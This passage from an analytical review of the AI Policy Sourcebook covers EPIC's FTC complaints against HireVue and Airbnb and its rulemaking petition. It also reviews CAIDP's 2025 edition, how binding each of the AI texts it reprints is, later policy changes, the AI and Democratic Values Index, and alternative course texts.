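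EPIC's *In re Airbnb* lists the same four OECD principles and four Guidelines as in the HireVue case, and at one point even names HireVue as the offender. It again omits the ban on secret profiling, which seems directly relevant to a hidden trustworthiness score. This time EPIC also cited binding law. It argued that Airbnb was a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would oblige the company to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and to show people their files. That argument also has a gap, because the Act covers firms that compile information in order to supply reports to third parties, and EPIC's summary does not identify any third party that received Airbnb's scores.

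Complaints deal with one company at a time, but in its petition of 3 February 2020, EPIC asked the FTC for a general rule on the commercial use of AI. The FTC can make such a rule if it has reason to believe an unfair or deceptive practice is "prevalent", and it can then seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly break the rule. EPIC argued that a rule would also prevent companies from using the defence that nobody had told them what the law required. To show that the problem was widespread, it cited HireVue, Airbnb and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, along with a survey in which 37% of businesses reported using some form of AI. Section 45(n) applies to rules as well as individual cases, so EPIC faced the same injury test and limit on the use of public policy.

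The petition is the only filing that clearly draws on the Sourcebook itself. Its footnotes link to the OECD, Universal Guidelines, ACM and IEEE texts online, then give the book's page numbers for them, so the book was a second source for documents the FTC's staff could already read for free. EPIC's legal arguments in the HireVue and Airbnb cases use the documents, and would have been the same without the book.

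The petition also shows why exact texts are worth consulting. EPIC told the FTC that both the OECD Principles and the Guidelines "strictly prohibit secret profiling", but only the Guidelines do. It also quoted a sentence about enabling human intervention "to ensure a fair and just society" as the OECD's fairness principle, but the version governments adopted does not contain that sentence. EPIC's own summary of the HireVue case included the adopted wording, which refers to a "capacity for human determination".

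EPIC promoted the book in its newsletter alongside this work. It ended its February 2020 item on the petition by noting that EPIC "also publishes the AI Policy Sourcebook", and a later item on the Airbnb complaint by saying that the book included the OECD Principles and the Guidelines. It mentioned the book again in March, when it reported its comments on the White House's draft guidance for agencies that regulate AI. In those comments, EPIC (2020) asked for bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring. Because it was proposing new policy and did not have to show a violation of existing policy, it could ask for the provisions that the OECD had left out.

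### What became of the complaints and the petition

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it would stop using facial analysis to assess applicants. EPIC (2021) linked the decision to its own complaint in the headline of its report. By EPIC's account, the company acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue continued to analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour.

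The complaint may well have contributed to the decision, since it drew press attention to HireVue. But the company was also under pressure from two binding Illinois laws. One imposed transparency and consent duties on employers using AI video interviews and, as Bloomberg Law reported when EPIC filed its complaint, was due to take effect in January 2020. The other was a biometric privacy statute, which the plaintiff relied on in *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*, a class action against the company.

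It is harder still to credit the OECD Principles or the Guidelines with HireVue's decision to stop using facial data. EPIC had used them to attack secret and unproven scoring, whatever data went into the score. HireVue kept the scoring, and EPIC itself said that the remaining analysis posed similar risks to privacy and fairness. Dropping the facial data addressed the objection to reading faces much better than it addressed the allegations based on the two texts.

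The FTC confirmed that it had received the HireVue complaint and declined to comment further, and it gave the same response to the petition, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). There is no known public FTC action against HireVue or Airbnb over these complaints. The National Law Review told employers that the FTC investigates once someone files a complaint, but EPIC's newsletter said in early 2020 that the FTC had failed to pursue many pending privacy complaints from EPIC and other groups.

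EPIC had reason to keep trying. *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, credited earlier EPIC complaints with leading to enforcement actions involving Facebook, Google, Snapchat and WhatsApp. EPIC began those efforts before either AI text existed, so they are evidence of its skill with the FTC rather than of the texts' influence.

On AI in general, the FTC moved partway toward EPIC's position. In April 2021 it published guidance warning businesses about racially biased AI. EPIC (2021) mentioned its own complaint and petition when reporting the guidance, but listed the FTC's earlier work and a medical study as its sources. That October, EPIC (2021) was still urging the FTC to make rules "as soon as possible".

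In August 2022 the FTC announced that it was considering rules on commercial surveillance, but it did not publish the text of a rule. It asked for comments on subjects including algorithmic error and discrimination, which were among the concerns in EPIC's petition. Some commissioners had these concerns before the petition. EPIC had quoted one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who raised the possibility of a rule on algorithms in January 2020, shortly before EPIC filed. A week after the FTC's announcement, EPIC (2022) wrote to the agency about new Airbnb software for blocking guests who seemed likely to hold parties, and again asked it to investigate the system in EPIC's 2020 complaint.

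The FTC is not known to have adopted the general rule EPIC wanted. In January 2026 the agency published another petition, from Andrew Gonzalez, for a rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI to profile customers or alter prices. PolicyRisk (2026) gave 23 February as the deadline for comments.

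## The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the 2025 edition

EPIC never published a third edition. On 21 April 2020, less than five months after EPIC first listed the second, its board announced that Rotenberg was leaving. In the announcement, EPIC (2020) praised his work on privacy and AI but gave no reason beyond a remark by the board's chair, Anita Allen, that "the time has come for new leadership". Rotenberg wrote at the end of the year that leaving "was not in the plan".

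That comment comes from his preface to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), where he also explains how CAIDP started. Tuan Nguyen, the director of the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation in Boston, brought him to the institute in summer 2020, and together they launched the center. Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts who founded the institute, called CAIDP its "newest project" in the foreword. Everyone who worked on the report was a volunteer. CAIDP has since become a separate non-profit organisation in Washington.

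CAIDP focused on the report, a ranking of countries, before it returned to the Sourcebook. CAIDP's publications page lists no edition between EPIC's 2020 edition and its own 2025 edition. The EU negotiated and passed its AI Act in those years, while the newest Sourcebook on sale still dated from 2019.

### What the 2025 edition contains

Rotenberg edited the new edition with Eleni Kyriakides, a lawyer who had worked at EPIC. *The AI Policy Sourcebook* (Rotenberg and Kyriakides, 2025) is a 566-page paperback (ISBN 979-8-218-60661-9) that costs $40 in print or $2.99 on Kindle. CAIDP gives the publication date as 2 April 2025, while a bookseller's record for *The AI Policy Sourcebook 2025* gives 24 March. Its pages are the same size as those of the 2019 edition, and it has more than two and a half times as many pages as either EPIC edition.

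CAIDP has put only a summary table of contents online, which lists each part's starting page. The lengths below are calculated from those page numbers.

| Part | First page | Pages | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | 1 | 8 | 1% |
| International Instruments | 9 | 276 | 49% |
| Domestic Laws | 285 | 72 | 13% |
| U.S. Executive Orders | 357 | 132 | 23% |
| Definitions of "AI Systems" | 489 | 4 | 1% |
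| AI Policy Resources | 493 | 74 | 13% |

The international part alone is longer than either EPIC edition. It almost certainly includes the EU AI Act, which has no part of its own, and the Act probably accounts for much of the growth. The Act takes up 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal, so if Rotenberg and Kyriakides reprinted all of it, it would fill about half of the international part.

The book gives 132 pages to American executive orders and 72 to national laws from around the world. CAIDP says it covers major laws and guidelines from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the United States and Europe, but 72 pages can't hold many of those in full, so a reader who wants a particular country's complete AI statute will probably need to look elsewhere. The section on orders is much more useful to American readers, but CAIDP doesn't list which orders it includes. President Biden's long 2023 order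 is very likely among them, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025, more than two months before the book came out.

The resources part has grown to a third the length of the entire 2019 edition. It includes national strategies, which CAIDP describes as "curated", along with reports and organisations.

CAIDP's description no longer mentions corporate texts, professional societies or Asimov, though the book may still include some of them. It again lists the Universal Guidelines for AI first, ahead of the OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the Council of Europe treaty and the AI Act. The summary contents have no part for civil-society texts, so the editors probably placed the Guidelines among the international instruments, alongside texts that governments negotiated and adopted.

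### Binding and non-binding texts

The 2025 edition combines statutes and a treaty with the older declarations, so Nemitz's remark that the first edition contained no binding law does not apply to it. Readers have to work out the legal force of each text for themselves.

| Text | Kind of text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU regulation | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign suppliers |
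| Council of Europe AI treaty (2024) | Treaty | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
| US executive orders | Presidential directives | Federal agencies, until a president revokes the order |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Intergovernmental recommendation | Nobody |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Intergovernmental recommendation | Nobody, though adhering governments make a political commitment |
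| Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Civil-society declaration | Nobody |

The AI Act is the only one of the six that lets regulators fine companies. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers emotions at work or in schools. It allows high-risk uses, such as recruitment software of the kind HireVue sold, but requires the supplier to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

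The Act also bans social scoring, by companies as well as governments. Unlike the ban in the Universal Guidelines, which covers only governments and does not depend on harm, the Act's ban applies only if a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

According to CAIDP, the Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, and countries outside Europe may join. States that join must ensure that their public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people whose rights a system violates have a remedy. The treaty is looser on private companies, since each state can either apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or address the risks through other measures that fit the treaty's purpose.

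CAIDP campaigned for the treaty and calls it the first legally binding one on AI. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, slides for a talk in Toronto in May 2026, Rotenberg (2026) counted 45 countries that had "signed or ratified" the treaty, but a government that has only signed has not yet agreed to be bound. The United States signed in 2024, and Rotenberg reports that the Trump administration has since stopped engaging with the treaty. He ended the talk by asking whether enough countries would ratify it to bring it into force. On that evidence, the treaty did not yet bind any country a year after the Sourcebook reprinted it.

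UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states. It covers subjects that the OECD mostly does not, such as culture and education, and states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Rotenberg classes it as soft law, like the OECD's principles. UNESCO puts the Recommendation into practice mainly through a "readiness assessment", in which a government examines its own laws and institutions. Governments face no penalty for declining to do one.

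### The OECD's revision of 2024

The OECD replaced its recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. It now asks AI actors to address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The revision extends their responsibility to uses outside a system's intended purpose, whether deliberate or not, and explicitly mentions environmental sustainability. The OECD also asks governments to make their different AI rules work together, because several governments had such rules by 2024 and the differences had become a practical problem.

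The most significant addition for civil-liberties readers is the safety principle's clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems. Overriding a system means replacing its decision with a human one. The clause applies only "as appropriate", so operators can judge for themselves which mechanisms a system needs.

The AI Act contains the same idea, with legal force but a smaller scope. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Companies and public bodies that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A suspension can be temporary, however, and CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) still recommends that governments adopt a "Termination Obligation" like the one in the Universal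 Guidelines.

The EU and the Council of Europe both wrote their definitions of an AI system to match the OECD's new one almost word for word, so that a company's product would not count as AI under one text and as ordinary software under another. The definition in US statute resembles the OECD's older wording. The four pages of definitions are useful because these differences are small and easy to miss unless the texts are side by side.

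### What has changed since publication

The part on executive orders has aged fastest. Trump has signed at least three more orders on AI since the book came out:

- The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the order of December 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, in *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), Trump told agencies to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and to withhold funding from states that regulate AI. It makes exceptions for some subjects, including children's safety.
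- Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is about security. It directs agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on making AI secure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.
- The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence" and to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead.

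The order of September 2026 changes the government's term for AI but not the law. It defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted it, the book's four pages of definitions would be out of date. For now, a search for new federal policy under either term alone will miss some documents, because those that follow the order use the new term, but some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

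The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The Act as passed in 2024 set most of the duties on high-risk systems for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The printed articles are still useful for learning what the EU requires, but the current version on the EU's website is the better source for the dates.

National laws have multiplied too. Rotenberg's slides list recent legislation in China, Japan, Peru, South Korea and Vietnam. Only the Korean law, which he dates to January 2025, clearly came early enough for the book. In the United States, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but had replaced it by May 2026, before it took effect. The new law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. From January 2027, companies will have to tell people within 30 days when an automated system contributed to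 a decision against them, and let them appeal to a human reviewer where commercially reasonable. These requirements are close to what EPIC wanted for HireVue's applicants.

CAIDP expected the book to become outdated and promised to post updates on its Sourcebook page. It set up five headings for them, including the AI Act and executive orders. In June 2026, 14 months after publication, all five were empty. CAIDP's home page still advertised the 2025 edition in July 2026, and no newer edition is known.

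### The AI and Democratic Values Index

CAIDP has been far more diligent about updating its ranking of countries, now called the AI and Democratic Values Index. It has revised the Index almost every year since releasing the first edition on 12 December 2020, a date given in *2020*, CAIDP's review of that year. Rotenberg modelled the Index on *Privacy and Human Rights*, an earlier survey that privacy advocates had expanded from a couple of dozen stapled pages to more than 1,100, too many for the printer to bind as one volume. The Index has also grown, from 30 countries in 2020 to 90 in 2026, and the latest edition has 1,739 pages in three volumes.

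The Index puts some of the Sourcebook's texts to work. CAIDP scores each country on twelve metrics and sorts the results into five tiers. Two of the metrics are whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it has implemented them. Others are whether it has endorsed the Council of Europe treaty and whether it is implementing the UNESCO Recommendation. Two more concern the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the rest cover matters such as public participation, algorithmic transparency and the existence of an independent agency for AI. (Rotenberg's slide reaches twelve by listing public participation twice.)

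Rotenberg separated endorsement from implementation in the first edition because governments often sign principles and then do little to implement them. He also admitted, "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." A researcher can check a list of signatories in a minute, but deciding whether a country has implemented a principle as general as fairness still takes judgement, and two careful researchers could disagree.

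The choice of metrics also reflects CAIDP's own programme. CAIDP helped to shape the treaty, campaigned for it and now marks countries down for not endorsing it. A government with strict domestic rules but doubts about the treaty would lose credit, though those doubts have little to do with how it treats its citizens. Canada is in the top tier for 2026 despite having no comprehensive AI statute, since its proposed act failed in Parliament. Rotenberg says the ranking reflects Canada's existing strengths, such as its privacy law and its rules for automated decisions by government.

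The United States fell to the third tier in 2026. Rotenberg blames the Trump administration's deregulation and its withdrawal from international bodies. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws may have kept the country from falling further. If so, the federal government benefits somewhat in the Index from laws that the December 2025 order was meant to challenge.

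### Teaching and alternatives

CAIDP suggests the Sourcebook as a companion text for courses on AI law, ethics and governance. Its own *AI Policy Clinics* are free semester-long programmes that had produced 1,407 graduates by January 2026. They concentrate on the Universal Guidelines, the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the AI Act and the treaty, all of which are in the book. The clinics also still list Biden's revoked order among the frameworks that shape international norms. However, CAIDP's description of the clinics does not name the Sourcebook as required reading.

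American law schools have a strong alternative in Aspen Publishing's *AI Law and Policy*, a volume of statutes, regulations and other documents that accompanies a textbook by Margaret Hu, a professor at William & Mary Law School. Hu arranges the volume by jurisdiction and gives far more attention to enforceable law. It includes acts of Congress, state laws from California and Colorado, and executive orders from Biden and both Trump administrations. It also includes the EU's GDPR, AI Act and laws on digital markets and services, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The appendices contain the voluntary risk management framework that many American companies follow.

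Aspen does not name the OECD, UNESCO or Council of Europe texts in its description of Hu's book, although a part on other international frameworks may include some of them. The Sourcebook is therefore the safer choice for a course on international policy, and Hu's book for a course on the law that American or European clients must obey. Hu's book is also partly out of date in print, because it includes the Colorado act that the state has since replaced.

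Hu has also compiled a casebook, Aspen Publishing's *Introduction to AI Law and Policy*, which organises primary sources by theme, with chapters on discrimination, transparency, privacy and human oversight. It includes court cases and complaints, from which students can learn how lawyers use a principle or a statute against a particular company. They cannot learn this from the OECD Principles alone.

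Free databases stay more current than any of these books. The OECD runs an online collection of national AI policies, with summaries and links, that covers many more countries than a 72-page book can. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has the text of Biden's 2023 order in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It also has an entry for the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which the Sourcebook could not include. Updating this quickly can mean less checking, though. A machine wrote the summary of the 2026 order, no editor had reviewed it, and AGORA tells readers to "use with caution" and go to the official source for the authoritative text.
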